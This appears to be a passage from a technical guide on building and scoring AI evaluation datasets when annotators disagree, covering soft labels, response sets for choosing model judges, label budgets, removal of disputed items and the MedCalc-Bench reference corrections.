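A soft label doesn't record who gave which answer. If the same two people at the shop always rank damage above lateness, their votes are predictable, but a 60–40 split doesn't show that. Basile proposed in 2020 that models for highly subjective tasks should predict each annotator's label, and that evaluators should score each prediction against the label that annotator gave.

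The 2025 shared task included this as a separate contest. It scored categories by the proportion of annotators' labels that the system got wrong, and ordered scales by the average gap between the predicted and actual rating, divided by the range of the scale (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025).

On the parcel email, a model that predicts "damaged goods" for everybody is wrong about three of the five annotators, and one that predicts "late delivery" for everybody is wrong about two. A model can also predict the correct share of votes for each label but assign them to the wrong people. If it predicts three votes for "late delivery" and two for "damaged goods", but gives the "damaged goods" votes to two people who chose "late delivery", its distance from the soft label is zero, yet it is wrong about four of the five annotators, an error rate of 80%.

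Keeping the annotators separate may even help a model predict the shares. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained MARBERT to predict each annotator separately and then combined the predictions, the average distance was 0.449, slightly better than the 0.471 from training on shares directly. Their data suited the method because the same three people labelled every comment in a dialect. In the 2023 shared task, some items had labels from only some of the annotators, and the iLab team suspected that its model's predictions for annotators who had not labelled an item had distorted the predicted shares.

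Scores of this kind apply only to the people in the dataset. The shop could use them to test whether a model has learned how its three managers sort email, but not whether it can predict how a new manager will sort it.

### STABLEVAL's expected credit

STABLEVAL, which Bonagiri and colleagues published in May 2026, asks annotators to grade a system's outputs instead of answering the items themselves. It assumes that each output has a true level of quality, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct. It estimates the annotators' habits much as the Dawid–Skene model does, including whether someone is unusually strict or lenient. The result is a probability γ_ic that output i belongs to level c. Where other methods would keep only the most probable level, STABLEVAL keeps all the probabilities and averages over them:

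credit(i) = Σ_c γ_ic v(c)

Here v(c) is the number of points for each level, for example 0, 0.5 and 1. A system's score is its average credit.

Suppose two annotators grade "damaged goods" as correct and three as incorrect, and each is right 70% of the time.

If the output is correct: 0.7² × 0.3³ = 0.0132

If it is incorrect: 0.3² × 0.7³ = 0.0309

Assuming both levels are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the output is correct is 0.0132 ÷ (0.0132 + 0.0309) = 0.30, so it scores 0.30 points. If one annotator switched sides, this score would rise to 0.70, while the score under majority vote would jump from 0 to 1. Smaller jumps should make rankings less sensitive to the choice of annotators.

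The results support this only in part. In simulations with known true levels, expected credit gave more accurate scores than majority vote but slightly less accurate scores than the ordinary Dawid–Skene method. On human data, expected credit gave the most stable rankings on MT-Bench. All three methods were perfectly stable on QAGS, a test of factual accuracy in summaries, but QAGS, like ConvAbuse, has only two systems to rank. On MSLR, a small dataset of medical summaries, expected credit was slightly less stable than the other two methods.

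The evidence for an advantage on real data therefore comes from one benchmark with six models. Stability is also a limited goal, since an alphabetical ranking of the models would be perfectly stable.

A deeper limitation is that STABLEVAL can express doubt about a single right answer but can't record that there are two. If 50 annotators, still with 70% accuracy, split 30 to 20 against "damaged goods", the answer's credit falls from 0.30 to about 0.0002. The same 40% of annotators defend it, but under the model they are now almost certainly wrong. That result is sensible if the output has one true level and the annotators make independent mistakes, but it is wrong for the parcel email. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that a model of this kind can obscure real minority views if its assumptions don't fit. Before using it, it would be worth testing whether there is one truth or several, with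 a diagnostic like the one Chew and colleagues propose.

### What a forced choice hides

In a *forced choice* format, annotators must pick exactly one answer, so their votes don't show whether they would have accepted another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, distinguish the answer an annotator picks from the annotator's *response set*, which is all the answers the annotator considers reasonable.

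Take the question "Is this reply toxic?" and suppose that raters who accept both answers pick No two times in three.

| Answers the rater finds reasonable | Share of raters | Pick Yes when forced | Pick No when forced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only Yes | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Only No | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Both | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| All raters | 100% | 40% | 60% |

The majority answer is No, at 60%, yet 80% of raters find Yes reasonable and 80% find No reasonable. A soft label of 40% Yes and 60% No doesn't capture this overlap either, because the same votes could come from a population in which 40% accept only Yes and 60% accept only No. There, 60% of raters would object to calling the reply toxic, compared with 20% in the example.

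The missing information is the probability that a rater who picked No would also have accepted Yes. Guerdan and colleagues call it β:

share who find Yes reasonable = share who pick Yes + β × share who pick No

In the example, β is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67, which gives 0.4 + 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.8. Because β could be anything from 0 to 1, when 40% of raters vote for Yes, the share who find Yes reasonable could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that every rater's view corresponds to exactly one option.

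An evaluator can fully specify the toxicity question by adding a third option, "Maybe", with the instruction to choose it whenever Yes and No are both reasonable. Alternatively, raters can tick every option they consider reasonable. If four of the shop's five annotators ticked "damaged goods" for the parcel email, a model that gave that answer would score 0.8, even though only two annotators picked it when they had to choose only one option.

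### Choosing a judge for toxic replies

Forced choices matter most when evaluators use them to select a model judge. Suppose a platform wants to block any reply that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic. The reply in the example should be blocked, since 80% of raters could reasonably call it toxic. One judge rates both answers as reasonable and happens to pick Yes when forced. Another rates only No as reasonable and picks No. Only the second judge matches the human majority, so it scores higher on the usual agreement test. But it would let the reply through, while the first judge would block it, which is the correct decision given the raters' response sets.

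In a preliminary version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues looked for this problem in toxicity ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the usual measure, *hit rate*, which is the share of items on which the judge's answer matches the raters' majority. The researchers then measured how often each judge's decisions to block or allow would match the raters' decisions. If β was 0.3 for the human raters, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 34.5% worse.

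That result depends on a value of β that nobody had measured. The dataset contained only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of values and worked out what the raters' response sets would have been for each. If β was 0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge and Mistral Small did 90% worse. Choosing a judge based on a wrong assumption about response sets could therefore do more harm than ignoring response sets.

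The researchers argued that 0.3 is plausible because the two models closest to the human ratings had estimated values of 0.32 and 0.44. But three other models had values between 0.04 and 0.11, and a model that picks the same answers as people doesn't necessarily accept the same alternatives.

The published version covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, with criteria including relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. Judges selected by forced-choice measures did up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the human response sets were again simulated. But on the inference dataset SNLI, for example, the judge with the best Cohen's kappa was also the best at estimating how often the rated property occurs.

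The models differed greatly in how they handled borderline cases. For the fluency of summaries, their estimated β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. This part of the argument doesn't depend on simulated people. Two judges who agree on what is reasonable but break ties differently will look like different judges in a forced-choice test.

Evaluators who have only forced-choice ratings can reduce the problem by comparing distributions instead of majority answers. One version of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure closely related to cross-entropy, did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The preliminary version recommended a different measure, so the best fallback may depend on the data. Asking raters for response sets on a small part of the data would be better. In the simulations, 100 pairs of forced-choice and response-set ratings were enough to recover most of the benefit.

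### How much harmful output does a system produce?

Using response sets can change the estimated rate of harm even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose a system gives 1,000 replies. Every rater considers 50 of them toxic and 850 harmless. The other 100 are like the example, where 40% of raters pick Yes and 80% consider Yes a reasonable answer. The toxicity rate is 5% if a reply counts as toxic when most raters pick Yes, but 15% if it counts when at least half of them consider Yes reasonable.

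The two figures measure different things, and reporting both shows how much of the total is borderline. The 15% figure is not the true rate that forced choices had concealed, because most raters could also reasonably call those 100 replies harmless.

The difference can also reverse a comparison. A second system with 60 plainly toxic replies and no borderline ones looks worse than the first by majority vote, at 6% against 5%, but much better by the broader count, at 6% against 15%. A company that wants to avoid only flagrant abuse should use the majority vote, while one that runs a service for children may prefer the broader count.

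In the toxicity study, raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated rate of toxic output at the 50% threshold. If raters answered only Yes or No, a reply would need at least 47.4% of the forced votes to reach the threshold at that value of β. The doubling would then require as many replies between 47.4% and 50% as there were above 50%. So many near-ties would be unusual, so other datasets may show a much smaller change. Larger values of β would still move many more replies over the threshold.

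### Objections to keeping disagreement in the score

The most serious objection is that a distribution of answers can make mistakes look like opinions. In the flight question from τ²-Bench, the right total was $708. If one of five annotators got $1,628, the soft label would give 80% to $708 and 20% to $1,628. A model that was certain of $708 would have a distance of 0.4 from that label, while a model that gave the wrong total a 20% chance and the right one 80% would have a distance of 0. A sum shouldn't have a soft label, but many interpretive datasets also contain mistakes, and a soft label rewards a model for predicting them.

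Beigman Klebanov and Beigman proposed in 2009 to score systems only on items where annotators largely agree. Basile and colleagues reject this because it discards information and hides what the task is really like, but their own approach doesn't deal with annotators' slips. Asking annotators to review their own reasons, as in VariErr, removes some slips but requires a second round of work. Response sets separate raters who reject an answer from those who merely preferred a different one, but raters can make slips just as easily when selecting a set as when choosing a single answer.

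Another objection is that the shares depend on who was asked. Each dialect group in Bazaid and Zubiaga's dataset consisted of two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31. If two of the three Egyptian annotators call a comment sexist, that tells us little about what Egyptians in general think. Even a random panel can misrepresent the population by chance. When a population is split 60 to 40, a random panel of five splits three to two in the majority's favour only 35% of the time.

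Soft labels and majority labels both depend on who the annotators were, and a majority label does not show this. But a soft label such as "67% sexist" looks like a survey result, and readers may trust it as one. It needs to come with the number of annotators and a description of who they were.

Many projects already collect three or five labels per item and discard the minority votes, so keeping those votes adds almost no cost. Collecting enough labels to estimate the shares accurately is expensive, and ticking every reasonable option takes more thought than picking one, but the evaluator can limit this extra work to a sample, as in Guerdan and colleagues' simulations.

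Some applications also need a single decision. The shop has to send the parcel email to a department, and a platform has to publish a comment or block it. A threshold turns a distribution into a decision, for example by blocking a comment if at least half of raters find "toxic" reasonable. The threshold is a policy choice and should be set before anyone sees which system it favours. Forced choices with a majority vote also create a policy, but one that nobody chose and that depends on how raters happen to break ties.

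Finally, a model's task may not require it to predict disagreement. A model that sorts email can be useful without predicting that 40% of readers would have sorted a message differently. Scoring it against a soft label would penalize it for giving one clear answer, even if that answer was good.

### Which method suits which task

A single reference answer remains the best choice for arithmetic, program behaviour and checkable facts. When any of several answers would meet a user's need, as in translation or replies to ambiguous questions, scoring against a set of acceptable answers comes closest to measuring what the user cares about. This requires the evaluator to be able to list those answers or have a grader that recognises them.

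Soft labels suit systems meant to estimate opinion, such as a tool that predicts how many readers will find an advertisement offensive, but soft labels need many annotators per item. Cross-entropy is the better measure for systems that output real probabilities, Manhattan distance is more practical for those that output whole votes, and Wasserstein distance suits rating scales. Predicting individual annotators' labels makes sense when particular people or groups matter and each has labelled many items.

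Expected credit suits cases where each output has a right grade but the graders are unreliable, as when people check summaries against a source. When the criterion is vague, such as toxicity or helpfulness, response sets give the most information for choosing a judge or estimating the rate of harmful outputs.

For the parcel email, the right method depends on what the shop does next. If one team handles both complaints, the shop can accept either answer. If late parcels and broken goods go to different teams, it needs a rule for emails that mention both and should score the model on whether it follows that rule.

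## Building evaluation data that deserves trust

The shop discovered that it needed a rule for emails with two complaints only after five people had labelled one. An evaluator can catch most gaps of this kind while building the test set, by working in this order:

1. State what the score should measure.
2. Write items that include the context a reader needs.
3. Pilot the items and instructions on a small sample.
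4. Collect independent judgements, with a reason for each.
5. Find out why the annotators disagreed on each disputed item.
6. Repair the item, or choose a scoring method that suits it.
7. Store every judgement.

### Before the main round of labelling

The shop wants each email to reach the team that can help the customer. The instruction "Name the main complaint" only approximates that goal, and it combines the skills of noticing what the customer complains about and deciding which complaint matters most. A model that never noticed the broken goods would answer "late delivery" and get full marks, as would a model that noticed both problems and weighed them. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability precisely, stating what the definition leaves out, and measuring the ability's components separately. In their review, 78.2% of benchmarks came with a definition, and 61.2% treated the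 ability as a composite of several others. A written purpose also lets the shop later choose the answer that serves that purpose instead of the one that won the most votes.

Each item should contain whatever the staff would see, such as the subject line and the order history. If the shop's export drops the subject line, annotators have to guess at something the staff could read. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed more often when a conversation lacked context.

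The emails should also be a random sample from a typical period. A set from the week of a courier strike would contain far too many emails about late parcels. According to Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on data that happened to be at hand. They give the example of questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

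A pilot tests the instructions rather than the models. It might have five annotators each label the same 50 emails, for 250 labels. If annotators disagree on ten of the emails for the same reason, one new sentence in the instructions may fix all ten. Finding the problem after the main round would mean paying for many of the labels again. Even *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024), which argues for one label per item in the main round, advises first collecting several labels per item on a small sample and using them to adjust the instructions and the choice of annotators.

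Annotators should work alone, without seeing each other's answers or a model's, because people tend to accept the suggestions they see. Asking for a one-sentence reason with each answer takes extra time, but it records why the annotator chose that answer. Annotators also need a way to report that an item has no clear answer. Rahbar, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Topic Matching in the Wild*, added an "ambiguous" option to their benchmark, which they built from call-centre transcripts. They reasoned that forcing a yes or no on a half-finished sentence would only add noise to the reference.

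### Finding the cause of each disagreement

A split vote can have four causes, each with a different remedy. It makes sense to check for them in the table's order, since an evaluator can't tell that a question is open without first ruling out the other three.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | The annotator rejects the answer on seeing it again later, without names | Leave the vote out of the reference, but keep it on record |
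| Missing information | The reasons assume different facts | Add the facts if real users would have them; otherwise make "can't tell" the reference answer |
| Vague criterion | The reasons agree on the facts but draw the line in different places | Define the term, or ask which answers each annotator finds reasonable |
| Open question | Annotators stand by different answers despite full information and a clear instruction | Accept several answers, store the shares, or remove the item |

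Sorting disagreements also takes judgement, so two people should sort a sample independently and compare results. Annotators' reasons are imperfect evidence, because someone who clicked too quickly can still come up with a good justification afterwards. The review should also include some undisputed items, to catch cases where annotators made the same mistake.

For the parcel email, the three annotators who chose lateness might write that the customer mentions it first. The other two might write that a late parcel, unlike a broken one, is still usable. A month later, all five stand by their answers, which rules out a slip. Nobody has assumed a fact that the others lack, and the staff would see only this email, so no information is missing. The annotators disagree about what "main" means, which the shop never defined.

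### Three legitimate outcomes for the parcel email

The shop can rewrite the question. If broken goods go to the returns team and late parcels to the delivery team, it might decide that the returns team takes every email that mentions damage. The instruction becomes "Name the team that should handle this email", followed by the rule, and the right answer is "returns". The model needs to see the rule, or the item tests whether it can guess the shop's policy. New annotators should label the rewritten item, since the original five know what the dispute was about. The shop should also check that the rule serves its purpose, since a rule to pick the first complaint would send this email about broken goods to the delivery team.

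The shop can accept both lateness and damage if one team handles both problems. Nobody chose "unhelpful support line", but some annotators might still accept it, so the shop should ask them before leaving it out.

The shop can also remove the email, for example if the test is only meant to measure whether a model recognises clear complaints, or if the managers can't yet agree on a policy for mixed emails. The shop should keep a record of the votes and why it removed the email.

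The shop should make this choice before it sees any model's output, because the choice affects the models' scores. A model that favours damage earns a point if it answers "damaged goods" and the shop accepts both answers, or if it answers "returns", the equivalent, under the new rule. A model that favours lateness earns a point only if the shop accepts both answers. If the shop removes the email, neither model earns a point.

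Whatever it decides, the shop should store all five votes, the reasons for them, a code for each annotator and the version of the instructions they followed. If the shop changes its policy next year, it can work out new reference answers without hiring anyone. Dorner and Hardt point out that when a dataset's makers release only majority labels, nobody else can study the disagreement or try another aggregation rule.

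### More annotators or more items?

Suppose the instructions are settled and the shop can afford 1,500 more labels. It could have five people label each of 300 emails, or one person label each of 1,500.

Dorner and Hardt show that single labels are the better choice if the aim is to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether the customer asks for a refund. Each annotator is right with probability q, independently of the models' errors, and one model's accuracy is higher than the other's by ε. On average, each email then adds this much to the better model's lead:

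expected lead per email = (2q − 1)ε

This is the same shrinkage that wrong keys cause on any two-option test. A majority vote of m annotators replaces q with a higher probability, M_m(q), and so increases the expected lead. But the same budget then covers only one email for every m that single labels would cover. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of emails, so single labels come out ahead if

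√m > (2M_m(q) − 1) ÷ (2q − 1)

For three labels, the right-hand side equals 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5 and so always less than √3 (about 1.73). Voting therefore never improves the labels enough to make up for the lost emails.

This comparison gives only the intuition. Dorner and Hardt's full proof uses Cramér's theorem, a result about the probability of rare events, and holds for sufficiently large budgets. For small samples, they calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, and single labels were consistently best.

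For the shop's 1,500 labels, suppose annotators are right 80% of the time and the two models have true accuracies of 85% and 80%.

| Labels per email | Emails | Reference answers that are right | Expected scores of the two models | Chance that the better model scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,500 | 80.0% | 71.0% and 68.0% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 500 | 89.6% | 77.7% and 73.8% | 94.6% |
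| 5 | 300 | 94.2% | 80.9% and 76.5% | 91.5% |

Single labels are the most likely to identify the better model, even though a fifth of the reference answers are wrong and both scores are at least 12 points too low. Those low scores are a serious problem if the shop wants to know how many emails a model will get wrong, and Dorner and Hardt make an exception for this case.

They make another exception when new items are expensive. Suppose that preparing an email, by removing personal details and adding the order history, costs as much as two labels. The shop's budget then covers 500 emails with one label each or 300 with three. Both designs rank the better model first about 89% of the time, and if preparation cost any more, three labels per email would be the better choice. This exception probably applies to many language-model benchmarks, since Bean and colleagues found that 43.3% included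 items their designers had written by hand.

The result also depends on the kind of mistakes annotators make. If the weaker model has learned to reproduce their errors, as some models did on RVL-CDIP, it may outscore the stronger one on single labels, and adding items only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Majority voting can help if most annotators don't share the errors. The theorem assumes that annotators are right more than half the time on every item, which rules out mistakes that most of them share.

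Collecting one label per item can still require more than one annotator. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* illustrates this with social media comments that people rated for toxicity in batches of 20. In its simulations, one model answered as the raters did and the other had 30% of its responses changed at random. Telling the models apart by accuracy took 500 labels when the simulation left out who had rated what, and 2,500 when it kept each batch's raters together. The simulation tried only a few label totals, so the fivefold increase is approximate. In both cases, one rating per comment was the best use of the labels.

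*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also supports collecting one label per item. It simulated repeated studies using documents with three ratings each, and found that rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each.

### When repeated ratings are worth the money

Dorner and Hardt assume that the right label is the one most annotators would choose. But for a question such as whether a comment is toxic, an evaluator may want to know how opinion is divided, and one label per comment can't show this. If 60% of 1,500 comments are labeled "toxic", opinion may be split 60–40 on every comment, or everyone may agree that 60% of the comments are toxic and the rest harmless.

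In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of task using five datasets, including ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety. They compared a model that matched the human distribution of answers exactly with one that matched a distorted version. For every dataset, at least one measure could tell the models apart with 1,000 labels or fewer in total, but this almost always took more than ten labels per item. Measures that compare whole distributions benefited most from extra labels per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* similarly found that, for rating scales, even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures.

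In the *Forest vs Tree* simulations, each model gives as many responses per item as the human annotators do, so having more responses per item gives a clearer picture of both. Some of the benefit may come from the models' repeated answers, which an evaluator can collect without hiring anyone.

The two lines of work mostly answer different questions.

| | One label on more items | Many labels on fewer items |
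| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | The answer most people would choose | The distribution of people's answers |
| Disagreement | Individual mistakes | Part of what the test measures |
| Model's output | One answer per item | Several answers, or a probability for each option |
| Typical measure | Accuracy | Distance between distributions |

Korn and Welty explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that adding items usually helps more than adding raters when the target is the majority vote. Capturing the range of opinion takes more raters, often over ten per item.

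The shop could split its budget by collecting one label for each of 1,000 emails and ten labels for each of another 50. The smaller group would show how often the staff disagree and whether the single labels are safe to use. If many of the 50 emails have close votes, the shop should find out why before it trusts the labels on the other 1,000.

### What removing disputed items costs

The easiest remedy is to remove the items that annotators can't settle. Rahbar and colleagues did this with a benchmark for software that listens to customer calls and shows the agent a help card when the customer raises a certain topic. Three annotators judged whether each utterance matched a topic. The researchers removed 73 pairs of utterance and topic, 45 because most annotators called them ambiguous and 28 because no answer had a majority. These were under 3% of the pairs, and 2,655 remained.

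The 73 missing pairs are too few to affect the main result. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash with a written description of each topic, had an F1 of 0.847, against 0.721 for a list of key phrases. Even if all 73 pairs were real matches, and the key phrases caught every one while Gemini 3 Flash missed them all, the published precision and recall imply that Gemini 3 Flash would still lead by about 0.80 to 0.75. Its lead over the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is only 0.014, and the missing pairs could reverse that.

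Removal took out only the most doubtful pairs, and some of the remaining ones are still unclear. The three annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 on the remaining pairs, about 24% of which were matches. These two figures imply that one annotator disagreed with the other two on roughly a fifth of the pairs.

Customers on live calls will still say things that are hard to interpret, and the software will have to either show a card or not. The published scores don't cover these cases. An evaluator could keep the 73 pairs as a separate group and count how often each system shows a card for them, since a system that often interrupts agents with guesses may be a nuisance.

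Each item an evaluator removes narrows what the score covers. The five annotators of the UPHELD conversation dataset all agreed on only about a quarter of the data, so keeping just the unanimous items would discard most of the test.

### Keeping the reference up to date

Some errors will survive even a careful procedure, and users will find them after release. Maintainers need a public place for error reports and a log of each correction, with the old answer, the new answer, the reason and who decided it. They should assign a new version number whenever the answers change and keep the old version available so that people can reproduce earlier scores. Scheduled audits should include randomly chosen items as well as those that models fail.

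MedCalc-Bench, a widely used medical benchmark, had problems that such a system could have caught sooner. It asks models to read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as the risk of readmission to hospital. Its makers had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts from each note, and scripts then computed the reference answers. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the 1,047 test items in three rounds:

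- Gemini 2.5 Pro audited each reference answer five times, along with the facts GPT-4 had extracted. At least four of the five runs objected to 279 answers (26.6%).
- Five fresh runs of Gemini calculated each answer from the notes, without seeing the original. They agreed closely enough to settle on an answer for 887 items. For 286 of these, or 27.3% of the whole test, the new answer differed from the original.
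- Three physicians recalculated 50 of the most disputed items, one physician per item, without seeing either answer. Their results agreed with the new answer on 37 items and with the original on 10.

If the physicians' verdicts held for all 286 disputed items, about 230 of the original answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test. This estimate excludes any errors among the 160 items on which Gemini's runs did not agree. The similar error rates in the first two rounds are only weak confirmation, because both rounds used the same model.

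This design saves physicians' time, since they reviewed 50 items instead of 1,047. But the new answers also differed from the physicians' answers on 13 of the 50, so adopting all of the new answers without further review would introduce new errors. Physicians didn't recalculate any items on which the old and new answers agreed, so mistakes that GPT-4 and Gemini share would remain in the benchmark.

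For 66 items, the new answer was "not available". One asks for a value that depends on albumin, a blood protein, but the notes don't give the patient's albumin level, and GPT-4 had used the haemoglobin figure instead. Another asks for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's was dangerously low. Ye and colleagues recommend keeping such items with the revised answer, because a safe system should recognise when it can't calculate a score. The instructions then have to state that the model may decline to answer. The shop could treat an email that contains no complaint the same way.

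Other items had several defensible answers. Some notes cover weeks of treatment, and the question doesn't specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Answers can also go out of date. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them to an equivalent amount of morphine. For daily methadone doses above 60 mg, older US guidance used a conversion factor of 12 and current guidance uses 4.7, so 80 mg used to count as 960 mg of morphine and now counts as 376 mg. Some states still use the older rule. An item like this should name the guideline and its year, so that auditors can later find every answer that depends on it.

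The corrections had a large effect on scores. On the 887 items with new answers, four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% when graded against the original answers. Ye and colleagues estimate that the original answers understate such models' accuracy by 16 to 23 points. Most of the new answers come from Gemini, though, so they would favor a model that makes the same mistakes.

Errors in the answers can also affect training, because developers reuse benchmark data to reward models for correct answers. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, changing only whether it learned from the old answers or the new ones. On the 50 physician-checked items, the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%. On three other medical tests, the difference was about one point.

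MedCalc-Bench also shows why version numbers matter. Its makers began releasing corrected versions in November 2025, with short notes that didn't explain how they had chosen the new answers. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test items and annotations. In January 2026, Anthropic published MedCalc-Bench scores for its models without giving the version. To find out which one it had used, Ye and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both, and it scored 62.6% on the original and 80.5% on version 1.2. Anthropic had reported 54.4%, so it had probably used the original.

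### What to report with a score

The annotators split three to two between lateness and damage on 200 of the shop's 1,000 emails. Suppose all five agree on the other 800.

| Scoring | Model that puts lateness first | Model that puts damage first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote, all 1,000 emails | 84% | 70% |
| Damage-first reference, all 1,000 emails | 64% | 90% |
| The 800 undisputed emails only | 80% | 87.5% |
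| Either answer accepted on the 200 disputed emails | 84% | 90% |

The model that puts damage first does better wherever the annotators agree. It loses under majority vote only because one more annotator preferred lateness. If the shop saw only the top row, it would probably buy the other model.

A report should give the scores on undisputed items separately, along with the scores under a second defensible reference, as Kulshreshtha and colleagues propose with their reference-sensitivity band. It should also state the aggregation rule, including how it handles ties and unreviewed disagreements.

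Developers need to report agreement item by item, or at least count the unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two votes. The average majority share in this example is 92%. A test with 600 unanimous emails and 400 with a single dissenter would have the same average, but replacing one annotator could not reverse any of its reference answers. Developers who can't publish their data can still publish these counts. Rahbar and colleagues, for example, kept their customers' transcripts private but reported how many pairs they had removed and why.

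Bean and colleagues recommend adding a margin of error, a description of the annotators, and measures that reflect the variation in subjective labels. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 32.4% included a human baseline.

These percentages also depend on people's judgement. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their average kappa was 0.52, which on a yes-or-no question means they agreed about 76% of the time. But differences in judgement alone are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16%. The review also covers only conference papers published up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks from AI companies and any recent improvement. Bean and colleagues have turned their recommendations into a checklist, which they suggest designers publish with each new benchmark, along with an explanation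 for every item they skipped.
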